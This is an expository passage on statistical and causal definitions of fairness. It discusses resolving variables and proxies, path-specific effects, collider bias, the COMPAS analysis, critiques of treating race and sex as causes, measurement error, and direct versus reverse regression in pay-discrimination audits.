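One objection is that the principle is empty. If "deserving" stands for whatever justifies inequality, then "treat the equally deserving equally" gives no guidance. Loi and colleagues accept that the word is a placeholder, and reply that they want a test that people with different theories of justice can all use. This reply works when the parties agree on J. The principle was enough to condemn the teacher without any controversial premise, and to explain why age was no excuse. In the scholarship case, the parties disagreed about J itself, so applying the principle can only clarify their disagreement.

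*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) takes a statistical approach and has the same limit. It proposes basing decisions on a prediction of the "desert decision", the one each person rightfully deserves, and assumes that this decision is independent of group among people with the same relevant traits. The paper acknowledges that a decision made by coin flip is also independent of group. Independence therefore can't identify what people deserve, so something else has to.

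Zheng, He and colleagues make the general argument in *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026). They asked six leading language models to create a fictional American chief executive, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Possible standards for judging this result include women's share of actual American chief executives (33.0%), their share of the population (49.8%) and an even split between the sexes (50%). The first figure accurately records who holds the job, but using it as the standard requires an argument that fiction should reproduce today's workforce, including the effects of past discrimination in hiring.

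Zheng and colleagues draw a parallel with conditional parity. Its formula doesn't make one choice of J more legitimate than another, so the choice of variables needs a justification from outside the mathematics. They caution that this is only an analogy, since a fictional executive isn't a person who receives a decision, but the need for an outside justification still applies. That justification may not single out one answer. Zheng and colleagues defend the population figure for their own purpose and leave open whether another standard could be justified equally well.

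This freedom is open to abuse, because a decision-maker with enough variables on file can probably find some J that excuses almost any gap. Suppose talented working-class applicants complain to the foundation, which has already seen the table of awards. The foundation can make the gap vanish by saying that it has always cared about effort. If poor applicants from professional families complain next, it can cite the quality of the projects.

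The framework partly guards against a similar trick with G, in which someone draws the groups so that their averages come out equal. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues would compare only groups in which membership is a plausible cause of inequality. They propose no such restriction on J, and it is hard to see what a purely statistical one would look like. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that regulators require an explicit justification of the chosen criteria and the resulting burdens. Zheng and colleagues point out that publishing the purpose of an evaluation lets readers contest it, though it doesn't stop an evaluator from changing the purpose when convenient.

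A stronger safeguard would be for the foundation to commit to a J before it sees the results, and to keep to it even if they are embarrassing. If effort justifies this year's awards, it must also govern awards in later years, including any year in which equally hard-working applicants from the two classes succeed at different rates. The law also limits a decision-maker's choices. These measures make it harder to pick a J in bad faith, but they can't prevent someone from sincerely choosing a bad one.

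Even people who share a theory may disagree about a particular variable. *Causal Humility* (2026) observes that the same variable can be a legitimate link between group and outcome in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. The science project, for example, reflects both the applicant's work, which the foundation wants to reward, and whether the applicant's school had a laboratory.

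## The case for judging each causal pathway separately

The science project reflects both the applicant's own work and the effect of a missing laboratory. A foundation accepts both influences if it uses the project as its J and discards both if it doesn't. Many statisticians and computer scientists would instead ask how group membership affects the decision, since it may do so by several routes, some of which can be acceptable while others are not.

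A causal diagram shows these routes as arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Suppose an employer scores job applicants from groups a and b. The employer adds 2 points for each unit of skill, subtracts 3 for an address in a poor district, and subtracts 1 for a name that suggests group b. Members of group b have one unit less skill on average than members of group a because they went to worse schools, and they are 40 percentage points more likely to live in a poor district.

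| Route from group to score | Calculation | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| G → D | 1 | 1.0 |
| G → skill → D | 1 × 2 | 2.0 |
| G → postcode → D | 0.4 × 3 | 1.2 |
| All routes | | 4.2 |

When effects add up, as they do here, each route's contribution to the gap is the product of the effects along its arrows. An auditor who controls for both skill and postcode finds a gap of 1 point. Someone who accepts the route through skill but not the one through postcode would object to 2.2 points of the total gap.

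### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, give two ways of sorting the routes. One uses resolving variables, which are variables that group membership influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any route runs from G to D without passing through a resolving variable. If skill is the only resolving variable, the employer's decision shows unresolved discrimination because of the direct route and the route through postcode. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint because every route is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable.

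The benevolent viewpoint allows every route except those that pass through a proxy, a variable that group membership influences and that should not affect the decision. With postcode as the proxy, the condition is

P(D | do(postcode = p)) = P(D | do(postcode = p′)) for all postcodes p and p′.

The expression do(postcode = p) means moving people to postcode p, rather than observing the people who already live there. If moving would change an applicant's score, the employer is discriminating by proxy.

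The two viewpoints can disagree about the same route. Suppose that the district also determines which school a child attends, so there is a fourth route, G → postcode → skill → D. The sceptic accepts this route because it passes through skill, but it is unfair from the benevolent viewpoint because it passes through postcode. Ignoring postcodes would not make the decision fair from the benevolent viewpoint. If growing up in a poor district lowers an applicant's skill by half a unit, the employer would have to look at the postcode and add a point to compensate.

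Removing unresolved discrimination can similarly require information about the group. A test score may reflect both skill and a handicap that the test imposes on group b. An employer who doesn't know who belongs to group b generally can't remove the handicap without also discarding information about skill. Judging each causal pathway separately may therefore require the employer to use group membership, which a rule of blindness forbids.

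### Path-specific fairness

The same variable can lie on both fair and unfair causal pathways, so some researchers judge pathways instead of variables. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive trait along certain causal pathways. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies this idea to individual decisions, defining a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person's group been different along the unfair pathways only.

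An applicant from group b with 6 units of skill who lives in a poor district scores 12 − 3 − 1 = 8. Changing her group along the direct route adds 1 point. If she would have lived in a better district as a member of group a, the postcode route adds 3 more, and her fair score is 12. The route through skill is allowed, so her skill stays at 6 even if it would have been 7 in group a. Changing her group along every route, including the one through skill, would give 14. If no routes are allowed, the condition becomes what *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) and others call counterfactual fairness.

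No record shows where she would have lived, and many people in group a live in poor districts too. The gap of 40 percentage points between the groups doesn't show which members of group b would have lived elsewhere. The individual version of the condition therefore needs stronger assumptions than a comparison of group averages does. To apply it, someone must also decide which routes are unfair, a judgment that *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves to ethical standards and the particular domain.

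### How comparing within departments can mislead

In the hiring example, comparing equally skilled applicants gives the same 2.2 points as adding up the effects of the unfair routes. The two methods can disagree when an unrecorded factor affects both the justified variable and the decision. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, included unrecorded aptitude in a diagram of Berkeley's admissions.

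Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a university with two departments, physics and history, and half of each sex are strong applicants. Within each sex, strong applicants are more likely than weak ones to choose physics. Women are more likely than men of the same ability to choose history. Fair committees admit all the strong applicants and nobody else. Biased committees do the same for men but reject some strong women.

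| | Physics, men | Physics, women | History, men | History, women | All men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 40 | 100 | 160 | 200 | 200 |
| Strong applicants | 75 | 36 | 25 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Admitted by fair committees | 75% | 90% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Admitted by biased committees | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 35% |

The fair committees appear to favour women by 15 points in both departments, although they never considered anyone's sex. Few women apply to physics unless they are strong, and many strong women apply to history, so the women are stronger than the men in both departments. Sex and ability are unrelated among all applicants but related within each department. Statisticians call department a collider here because the arrows from sex and ability both point to it.

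The biased committees turn away 6 strong women in physics and 24 in history, yet an auditor who compares men and women within each department finds no gap, because conditional parity holds exactly. The formula that splits the overall gap into explained and unexplained parts would attribute all 15 points to women's choice of department.

If the university had recorded ability, comparing men and women of equal ability would give the right answer in both cases. Without that record, the overall rates are the better guide here only because the men and women are equally strong. Women's small advantage within Berkeley's departments is therefore compatible with both fair committees and committees that held women to a higher standard.

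### How much an allowed pathway may carry

Calling skill a resolving variable doesn't limit how much weight the employer gives it. If the employer counted each unit of skill as 10 points instead of 2, the group gap that comes through skill would grow from 2 points to 10, and nobody could object on the grounds described so far.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, add a limit. They divide the difference between two groups into three parts:

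difference = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect.

The indirect effect runs through traits that group membership influences, such as a criminal record. The spurious effect comes from traits that are associated with group membership but not caused by it, such as age when one group is younger. The parts add up because three steps lead from the predictions for white defendants to those for non-white defendants, and each step contributes one part of the difference. The first changes the white defendants' race only where it acts directly on the prediction. The second also changes their criminal records to what they would have been if the defendants were non-white. The third replaces these defendants with the actual non-white ones, whose ages and sexes differ.

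A business-necessity set lists the parts that are allowed to differ. (The name comes from discrimination law, where an employer may defend a practice as necessary to the business.) The rule for each part is then

- outside the set: effect on D = 0;
- inside the set: effect on D = effect on Y.

An employer may thus let skill lower group b's scores only as far as skill lowers the group's actual performance. If the set is empty, all three parts must be zero, and the result is statistical parity. If the set contains everything, the prediction should reproduce all the variation between groups in the outcome. This leads to predictive parity, Plečko and Bareinboim's name for sufficiency. Other sets produce criteria between these two.

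The rule guarantees less at the upper end than this suggests because, like base-rate tracking, it compares averages. A program could pass even if it swapped the high and low scores within one group. The same score would then correspond to a different risk in each group, which violates sufficiency. A predictor that accurately estimates risk from all the recorded variables avoids this problem.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the rule to COMPAS, using records from Broward County in Florida. They imagine a court that allows differences due to age and sex, but not direct effects of race or effects through earlier offences and the current charge. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rates were for non-white defendants than for white defendants. Each total is the sum of the three parts.

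| | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Through offences and charge | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
| Through age and sex | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Total | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

COMPAS fails on the first two parts, which should have been zero. The 3.75 points through age and sex are close enough to the 3.17 in actual reoffending to pass. Plečko and Bareinboim also trained a model after removing the forbidden effects from the data, and its adjusted predictions pass on all three parts. If the court had allowed the effect through offences, the target for that part would have been 5.06 points. COMPAS's 7.73 would still look too high, though the margins of error, between 1 and 2 points on each figure, leave some doubt.

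The direct effect of 6 points is harder to interpret than its name suggests because it includes every influence of race that doesn't pass through a variable in the diagram. COMPAS relies on a long questionnaire that doesn't ask about race, so the 6 points could come from answers that the diagram leaves out, some of which a court might have accepted.

In another experiment, Plečko and Bareinboim tried four sets of allowed variables on the same data. The empty set came closest to statistical parity and furthest from predictive parity. The set that allowed offences, age and sex did the reverse, and was more accurate. They argue that this frees designers from a false choice between the two criteria. But the criteria still conflict whenever the groups' outcomes differ, so designers have to choose which variables to allow instead.

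### A world in which group has no effect

The imaginary court removed everything that race causes and kept the differences in age and sex. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) defend this choice in *What Is Fairness?*. They start from the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, which they trace to Aristotle. They argue that when a society protects an attribute such as ethnicity, it can choose to take responsibility for that attribute's consequences instead of leaving them with the individual. A judge should then act on the risk a defendant would pose in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where ethnicity has no effect on reoffending, directly or indirectly.

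Counterfactual fairness involves imagining the person in another group in the same world, whereas Bothmann and colleagues keep the person's group fixed and imagine a different world. They reject allowing some causal pathways because they think it doesn't reflect many current laws, although they accept that the laws may change.

Nabi and Shpitser had already proposed training models on data from an approximate "fair world", but *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes a serious difficulty with using them. A new job applicant comes from the actual world, and there is no obvious principled way to know what that person's record would have been in the fair one. Bothmann and colleagues address this by preserving ranks. If a non-white defendant has fewer earlier offences than 95% of non-white people of the same age, the researchers replace that number with the number for a white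 person who holds the same rank among white people of that age.

Applying this method to the COMPAS data reduced one 63-year-old non-white man's count of earlier offences from 23 to 15, and his predicted risk of reoffending fell from 83% to 30%. Predictions for non-white defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, though 24% of these defendants received a higher prediction than before. Predictions for white defendants barely changed on average.

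However, the predictions for some white defendants changed a great deal. The prediction for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 earlier offences fell from 94% to 53%, although her record stayed the same. The weight of each earlier offence in the model had fallen by two-thirds after the adjustment. Bothmann and colleagues expect that such relationships may differ between the two worlds, but it is hard to see why removing the effects of race should make a long record so much weaker as evidence about her. The adjustment may also have blurred the link between offences and reoffending. Nobody can check this by observing the fictitious world, and Bothmann and colleagues leave measures of an adjustment's validity to later work.

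### Whether race and sex can be separated from their effects

All these methods treat group membership as separate from schooling, postcode or a criminal record, and as a cause of them. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to causal diagrams. These diagrams rely on modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a mechanism that could change while the others stay the same. Without this assumption, we couldn't calculate the direct effect of sex on admission while holding the choice of department fixed.

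They use religion to illustrate the problem. Suppose a diagram shows Catholicism as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in the Resurrection. Modularity implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while Catholicism and its other effects stayed the same. That is absurd, because the Mass is part of what makes the religion Catholicism. An individual Catholic can skip Mass without changing what the religion is. The relation between Catholicism and the Mass is constitutive rather than causal, just as August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere and doesn't cause it.

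In the same way, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, part of what sex means in our society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject. Being a woman would mean something different in a society where as many women as men applied to study mathematics. They therefore doubt that knowing how a university would treat women in that society tells us whether admissions are discriminatory in ours.

They support this with a comparison to attached earlobes. An interviewer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind. Sex discrimination is a different kind of wrong because sex affects how people fare in education, work and much else. If sex were only a bodily trait, and these patterns were effects separate from it, sex would be like having attached earlobes, and the causal arrow from sex to admission would be of no special concern.

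This comparison shows that social patterns explain why sex discrimination matters so much, but it doesn't quite show that the patterns are part of sex. Smoking matters because it causes cancer, but cancer is not part of smoking. The Catholic example is more convincing because the practices plainly belong to the religion. Someone could reasonably deny, though, that choosing history over physics belongs to being a woman in the same way.

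### Replies to the objection

Some researchers respond by studying the perception of race instead of race itself, an approach that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe as the predominant one in causal inference. This approach fits the direct route in the hiring diagram, where the employer reacts to a name. But Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that perception can't replace race throughout the diagram. The employer's perception of an applicant today can't explain why she received a poor education years ago.

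Weinberger starts from an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The researchers changed only a signal of race, but the result is still evidence about race. Weinberger compares this with labelling a genuine painting a forgery to see how much less buyers will pay. The test shows how authenticity affects price, even though the painting stays genuine throughout. Social convention makes authenticity valuable, but a painting's authenticity is still distinct from its label.

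Weinberger accepts that this works only when researchers can isolate the signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man performing Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performing Donald Trump's, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, partly because he smiled so much. Since people interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, a fair test might have to change the smile too, and then the tone of voice and much else. If the list of changes has no end, the question of what Clinton's gender caused no longer has a clear meaning. But abandoning causal claims altogether would also cause problems, because a law against racial discrimination needs a way to distinguish rejecting someone because of race from rejecting them out of simple dislike, which employers are often free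 to do.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think Weinberger's reply assumes too much. It requires that names and schools merely signal race, but the objection is that they partly constitute race. Their solution uses two diagrams. For a bird trained to peck at anything red, one diagram can show exact shades, such as crimson and cyan, and another can show broad colours, such as red and blue. Changing red to blue always changes the shade too, but this is not a problem if shade and colour are in separate diagrams. In the same way, race can appear in one diagram and the traits that constitute it in another, so that changing those traits is a way of changing race.

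Race can be treated as a single cause only if different ways of changing it have roughly the same effect. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé might not have the same effect as changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues think that whether such effects are similar enough is largely an empirical question. They also accept that deciding which traits to vary along with race, and which to hold fixed, is partly a moral question.

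Whether a decision counts as discrimination can depend on which variables are held fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about an employer who fired a gay man, a majority of the US Supreme Court found sex discrimination because a woman attracted to men would have kept the job. The dissenters agreed about the facts but held sexual orientation fixed, comparing him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost the job.

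The replies are enough to defend experiments like the one with résumés, but they are a weaker defence of the hiring diagram. If living in a segregated district is part of what race is, an employer who marks down applicants from that district is discriminating directly, and there is no separate postcode pathway to judge. Someone has to decide which traits are part of group membership before drawing any arrows, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about which effects are direct.

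### Checking the diagram

People who agree about what race and sex are may still be unable to tell which diagram is correct. The biased committees admitted 30 of the 40 women who applied to physics and 40 of the 160 who applied to history. Fair committees would have produced the same records if those 70 had been the only strong applicants among the women. Without a measure of ability, we could not tell the two explanations apart, even with data on more applicants who followed the same patterns.

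Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, no criterion based only on the recorded data can always determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. They construct two worlds with identical data. In one, group membership influences a qualification X, which determines how likely the outcome is, and the best predictor is X. In the other, the best predictor adds a person's group, coded as +1 or −1, to another recorded variable, and the sum always equals X. If X is a resolving variable, the first predictor is acceptable and the second is not, yet both give every person the same score.

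The second world depends on an exact numerical coincidence, and standard assumptions rule such coincidences out. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors. Hidden causes are a more common problem. Plečko and Bareinboim can calculate their three effects from the COMPAS records only because they assume that the diagram omits no hidden common causes. Unrecorded ability violated that assumption in the university example. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) likewise describes the need for a valid diagram as a practical limit on using resolving variables.

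These problems aren't a reason to prefer ordinary statistical comparisons. An auditor who compares admission rates within departments and interprets the result as a measure of bias also assumes that no unrecorded ability affects both which department people apply to and whether they are admitted. A causal diagram at least makes this assumption visible, so someone who knows the university can dispute it.

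Experiments can test some of the arrows. The university could give its committees copies of the same files with men's and women's names swapped, which would expose committees that hold women to a higher standard. No similar experiment could show how much skill the applicants from group b would have had if they had grown up in group a.

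## What random error in a justified variable does to the comparison

To compare equally skilled people, an auditor needs to know how skilled they are, but most measures of skill are partly affected by luck. One candidate sleeps badly before a test, and another guesses several answers correctly. Errors like these can make a fair employer appear to discriminate, even though they average out to zero in every group.

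### How noise creates a gap

Suppose an employer knows everyone's ability and pays for nothing else, so that pay equals ability: D = J. Members of group a have one unit more ability on average than members of group b. The auditor sees only a test score,

W = J + noise,

where the noise has nothing to do with ability or group. The reliability of the test is the share of the variation in scores, within a group, that comes from ability:

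r = var(J) / [var(J) + var(noise)].

The auditor then fits a regression, with G = 1 for group a and G = 0 for group b:

D = constant + slope × W + gap × G.

The slope comes from comparing people within each group. Since D = J and the noise is unrelated to J, the covariance of pay and score is simply var(J), so

slope = cov(D, W) / var(W) = var(J) / [var(J) + var(noise)] = r.

Someone who scores one point above the group's average earns only r units more than average, because some high scorers were merely lucky. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. The noise cancels out of the group averages, however, so group a is still ahead by a full unit in both pay and score. The regression attributes r of that unit to scores and the rest to group membership:

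gap = 1 − r.

At a reliability of 0.8, the auditor finds that members of group a earn 0.2 more than members of group b with the same score, although the employer paid everyone exactly what their ability was worth. Random variation in pay, say from negotiation, would not change the slope or the gap.

More generally, if group a leads by μ units of ability and the employer pays that group a real premium of δ, the auditor will find a gap of δ + (1 − r) × μ. Noise therefore exaggerates the advantage of whichever group has the higher average. It can also hide discrimination against that group. If the employer in the example underpaid group a by 0.2, the auditor would find no gap. The noise is harmless only when the groups have the same average ability.

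A bigger sample doesn't correct for random error in a control variable. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. The false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 runs of the simulation.

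Tests of this kind should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. For samples of 30,000 with fairly weak correlations, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a rate of 25% when reliability is 0.8 and 76% when it is 0.4. A large sample only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. False alarms become rare again in their calculations when reliability is close to zero, because the variable of interest is noisy too and no effect is detectable. An auditor of pay can't expect false alarms to become rare in this way, because group membership is usually recorded with much less error than ability. As the measure of ability becomes less reliable, the false gap grows until it equals the whole difference in average pay.

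### Correcting for reliability

An auditor who knows the reliability can repair the comparison by dividing the slope by it:

corrected gap = difference in average pay − (slope / assumed reliability) × difference in average score.

In the example both differences are 1 and the slope is 0.8, so everything depends on the assumed reliability.

| Assumed reliability | Corrected slope | Corrected gap |
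|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 (the true value) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | −0.14 |

The right correction clears the employer. An auditor who wrongly assumes 0.7 will conclude that the employer discriminates against group a.

The records only loosely limit the choice of reliability. If the errors in pay and in scores are unrelated, reliability can't be lower than the squared correlation between pay and score within a group. When pay follows ability exactly, as in the example, that floor is 0.8, so an auditor could rule out a reliability of 0.7. But if only 80% of the variation in pay within each group comes from ability, the floor drops to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and every row of the table fits the same records. Two experts could then agree about every salary and score but disagree about which group the employer favours, because the answer depends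 on the reliability, which has to come from outside the data.

### Several noisy variables

We know the direction of the error when there is one noisy variable, but we may not when there are several. Suppose the employer pays equally for two skills, D = J₁ + J₂, and group a leads by 0.2 on the first and by 1 on the second. Within each group, each skill has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The auditor has an exact record of the second skill, but the test of the first has a reliability of 0.8.

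The regression now gives a slope of 0.75 for the noisy score and 1.125 for the exact one. Multiplied by group a's leads, these slopes predict a pay difference of 0.15 + 1.125 = 1.275 units. The actual difference is 1.2, so group a appears underpaid by 0.075, even though it leads on both skills and the employer is fair. Because the two skills are correlated, the exact record partly acts as a proxy for the badly measured skill. Group a is far ahead on the exact record, so the regression overestimates how much of the badly measured skill its members have.

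Goldberger (1984), in *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination*, worked out the general case and could not say whether the measured gap would be too large or too small. An auditor with ten imperfectly measured qualifications therefore can't assume that the true gap is smaller than the measured one.

### Kelley's formula

The false gap has a close relative in testing. If two people from different groups have the same score, our best guess is that the one from the higher-scoring group is abler, since a high score is more likely to be luck in a group where high ability is rare. A formula named after the American psychologist Truman Kelley makes the adjustment:

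best estimate of J = r × W + (1 − r) × group average.

Two people both score 70 on a test with a reliability (r) of 0.8. For the one whose group averages 50, the estimated true score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66. For the other, whose group averages 60, it is 68. The 2-point difference is the same false gap as before, equal to 1 − r times the 10 points between the group averages.

The argument for using these estimates, even if doing so seems discriminatory, is that they are accurate. Among people who score 70, average ability is 66 in the lower-scoring group and 68 in the other. An employer who ignores this will overestimate both candidates, and the one from the lower-scoring group by more. The same reasoning supports calibration, the requirement that a score mean the same thing whatever a person's group.

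The candidate from the lower-scoring group can answer that ability is what counts. Among people whose true ability is 70, scores average 70 in both groups because the noise cancels out, but the adjusted estimates average 66 in the lower-scoring group and 68 in the other. Raw scores therefore satisfy conditional parity given J, since they treat equally able people alike, while Kelley's formula violates it. The 2-point penalty also grows as the test becomes less reliable, and would be 5 points at a reliability of 0.5. An employer who saves money by using a poor test therefore puts able members of the lower-scoring group at a greater disadvantage.

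Suppose a job requires an ability of at least 70, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The employer can set the cut-off at a score of 70 for everyone, or at an estimated ability of 70, which corresponds to a score of 72.5 in one group and 75 in the other.

| | Group averaging 60 | Group averaging 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores: capable people who pass | 78% | 72% |
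| Raw scores: people who pass and are capable, as a share of all who pass | 64% | 40% |
| Kelley's estimates: capable people who pass | 62% | 35% |
| Kelley's estimates: capable people as a share of all who pass | 77% | 71% |

With Kelley's estimates, a pass means nearly the same thing in both groups, but a capable person from the lower-scoring group is little more than half as likely to pass as a capable person from the other group. Even with raw scores, that person is slightly less likely to pass, because capable members of the lower-scoring group tend to be closer to the cut-off. In 1989 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences defended adjusting employment test scores in the opposite direction from Kelley's estimates, arguing that selection errors affect minority workers more. Such adjustments became illegal within two years.

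Each answer is correct about its own comparison. For someone who accepts ability as J, the candidate's answer is stronger, because the criterion applies to people with equal ability, not equal scores. The accuracy argument also depends on which groups count, as calibration did. If the candidate from the lower-scoring group went to a school whose pupils average 80, the same formula, using the school's average, would raise the estimate from 66 to 72. A more reliable test would weaken both complaints.

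### Equal qualifications or equal pay

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, noisy measures of qualifications led to a dispute about how to prove pay discrimination. The usual method, direct regression, compares the pay of men and women with equal qualifications. Its critics proposed reverse regression, which compares the qualifications of men and women with equal pay. If an employer underpays women, they reasoned, the women at any given salary should be better qualified than the men.

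Direct and reverse regression can contradict each other. In the fair employer example, the score has a reliability of 0.8 and ability accounts for 80% of the variation in pay. At equal scores, members of group a earn 0.2 more, which suggests a bias in their favour. But at equal pay, they score 0.2 higher, which suggests a bias against them. Expressed in pay, the second result is a shortfall of 0.25, exactly what the correction formula gives for an assumed reliability of 0.64. Using direct regression amounts to assuming that the score measures ability perfectly, and using reverse regression amounts to assuming that pay follows ability perfectly.

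Real data show the same pattern. In the 1960 US census, white men with four years of high school had a median income of $5,529, compared with $3,735 for non-white men. But among men who earned between $5,000 and $6,000, white men had a median of 11.4 years of schooling, compared with 10.4 for non-white men. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found that male faculty at the University of Illinois earned about $2,000 more than female faculty with the same number of publications, but that the women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men with the same salary.

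Conway and Roberts (1983), in *Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination*, applied direct and reverse regression to data on 274 employees of a Chicago bank, only 37 of whom were women. Goldberger reports that direct regression showed men earning about 16% more than equally qualified women, while reverse regression showed a gap of about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Employers accused of discrimination stood to benefit from this new method, and some were already using it in court.

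### When each regression is right

Goldberger objected that advocates of reverse regression confused incomplete records with noisy ones. An employer usually knows more about employees than the auditor does, but leaving out that extra knowledge doesn't bias direct regression if it favours neither sex among people with the same recorded qualifications. Whether a method works depends on how the recorded qualifications relate to the employer's assessment of productivity, and Goldberger compared three possible relationships.

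The qualifications may be causes of the assessment, as when the employer rewards degrees and years of experience as such. They may instead be signs of it, as when publications and prizes both reflect a quality that the employer judges directly. Or each may be a noisy measure of a true qualification that the employer rewards. Goldberger gave a numerical example of each, with a real premium for men of 1 and pay that follows the assessment exactly. Direct and reverse regression then estimate the premium as follows:

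| Recorded qualifications are | Direct regression | Reverse regression |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of the assessment | 1 | −1.5 |
| Signs of the assessment | 1.43 | 1 |
| Noisy measures of its causes | 2.33 | 1.27 |

Direct regression is right in the first case, where reverse regression would wrongly indicate that the employer discriminates against men. Reverse regression is right in the second case, but only because pay follows the assessment exactly, and any random variation in pay would make it underestimate the premium. In the third case both estimates are too high, which refutes some economists' suggestion that the two methods give upper and lower limits for the true value.

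An auditor can also test the second case. If every qualification is a sign of the same assessment, a separate reverse regression for each qualification should give the same premium, apart from chance. For the Chicago bank, the six estimates ranged from −1.07 to 1.54 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a direct estimate of 0.148. The sample included so few women that even this spread was statistically compatible with a single premium. The test therefore did not reject the model, but that result reflects the small sample more than anything about the bank. In a national survey with 4,542 observations, Goldberger decisively rejected the model for both sex and race. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, applied the test to faculty salaries at a large university and got 11 inconsistent estimates.

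These failures count against reverse regression, but they don't show that direct regression is correct, since it has its own assumptions. *Wage discrimination*, which defends the reverse method, likewise says the choice between the two methods depends on assumptions about how employers set wages.

Birnbaum (1985) considers both extremes implausible. Counting a professor's publications can't measure scholarship perfectly, and salaries depend on outside offers, negotiating skill and the state of the university's budget. Birnbaum therefore asks which results could occur without any bias. Assume that a single quality lies behind both salary and measured merit, and that their errors are unrelated to each other and to sex. Without bias, the following must then hold:

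c ≤ (correlation of sex with salary) / (correlation of sex with merit) ≤ 1/c,

where c is the correlation of merit with salary. If c is 0.6 and sex has a correlation of 0.3 with merit, any correlation between sex and salary from 0.18 to 0.5 is compatible with an unbiased employer. If c is 0.9, the range shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.33.

When women earn less than equally qualified men and are also better qualified than equally paid men, the result falls outside this range, and the employer can't attribute it to this kind of random error. But an employer may still favour men when the two regressions give conflicting results, as in Goldberger's first example.

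Conway and Roberts also argued, on ethical grounds, that equal qualifications at equal pay is a legitimate standard of fairness, however employers set pay. Goldberger set this argument aside. In symbols, direct regression tests whether D ⊥ G | W, and reverse regression tests whether W ⊥ G | D. This is another form of the disagreement between separation and sufficiency, and better measurement wouldn't end it. Suppose the auditor could record ability perfectly, but pay still included some luck. If men were abler on average, an employer could pay equally able men and women equally on average, and the men at any given salary would still be abler on average than the women. A man might resent earning the same as less able women, but less able men would earn that salary too, so his complaint seems to be about luck rather than sex.

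### Yes-or-no variables

Many audits use a category instead of a score. Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, give the example of a program that flags toxic comments online. To see whether it treats comments about different groups alike, an auditor might compare only comments on the same topic, but often has to rely on another program to identify the topic. Let J = 1 if a comment is really on the topic and W = 1 if the other program says so. The auditor wants

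P(D = 1 | J = 1, G = a) − P(D = 1 | J = 1, G = b)

but can compute only the same difference with W in place of J.

Precision is the share of cases with W = 1 that have J = 1, and recall is the share of cases with J = 1 that have W = 1. If both are at least 1 − e in each group, the measured gap is wrong by at most 2e. Wrongly included and missed cases together shift the rate within each group by at most e, and the two groups' rates may shift in opposite directions. With precision and recall of 0.9, the error could be as large as 0.2, which is larger than many of the gaps that auditors look for.

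That is the worst case. When Prost and colleagues drew the unknown rates at random, 95% of the errors were less than about half the limit. Errors can cancel within a group, if W wrongly includes about as many cases as it misses and both kinds have similar outcomes. They can also cancel between groups, if W makes the same mistakes in both and the groups' outcomes differ only by a constant amount. Combining these conditions gives a tighter limit:

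error ≤ 2 × min(e, u, v) + ε₂ × (2e + u) + ε₁ × v.

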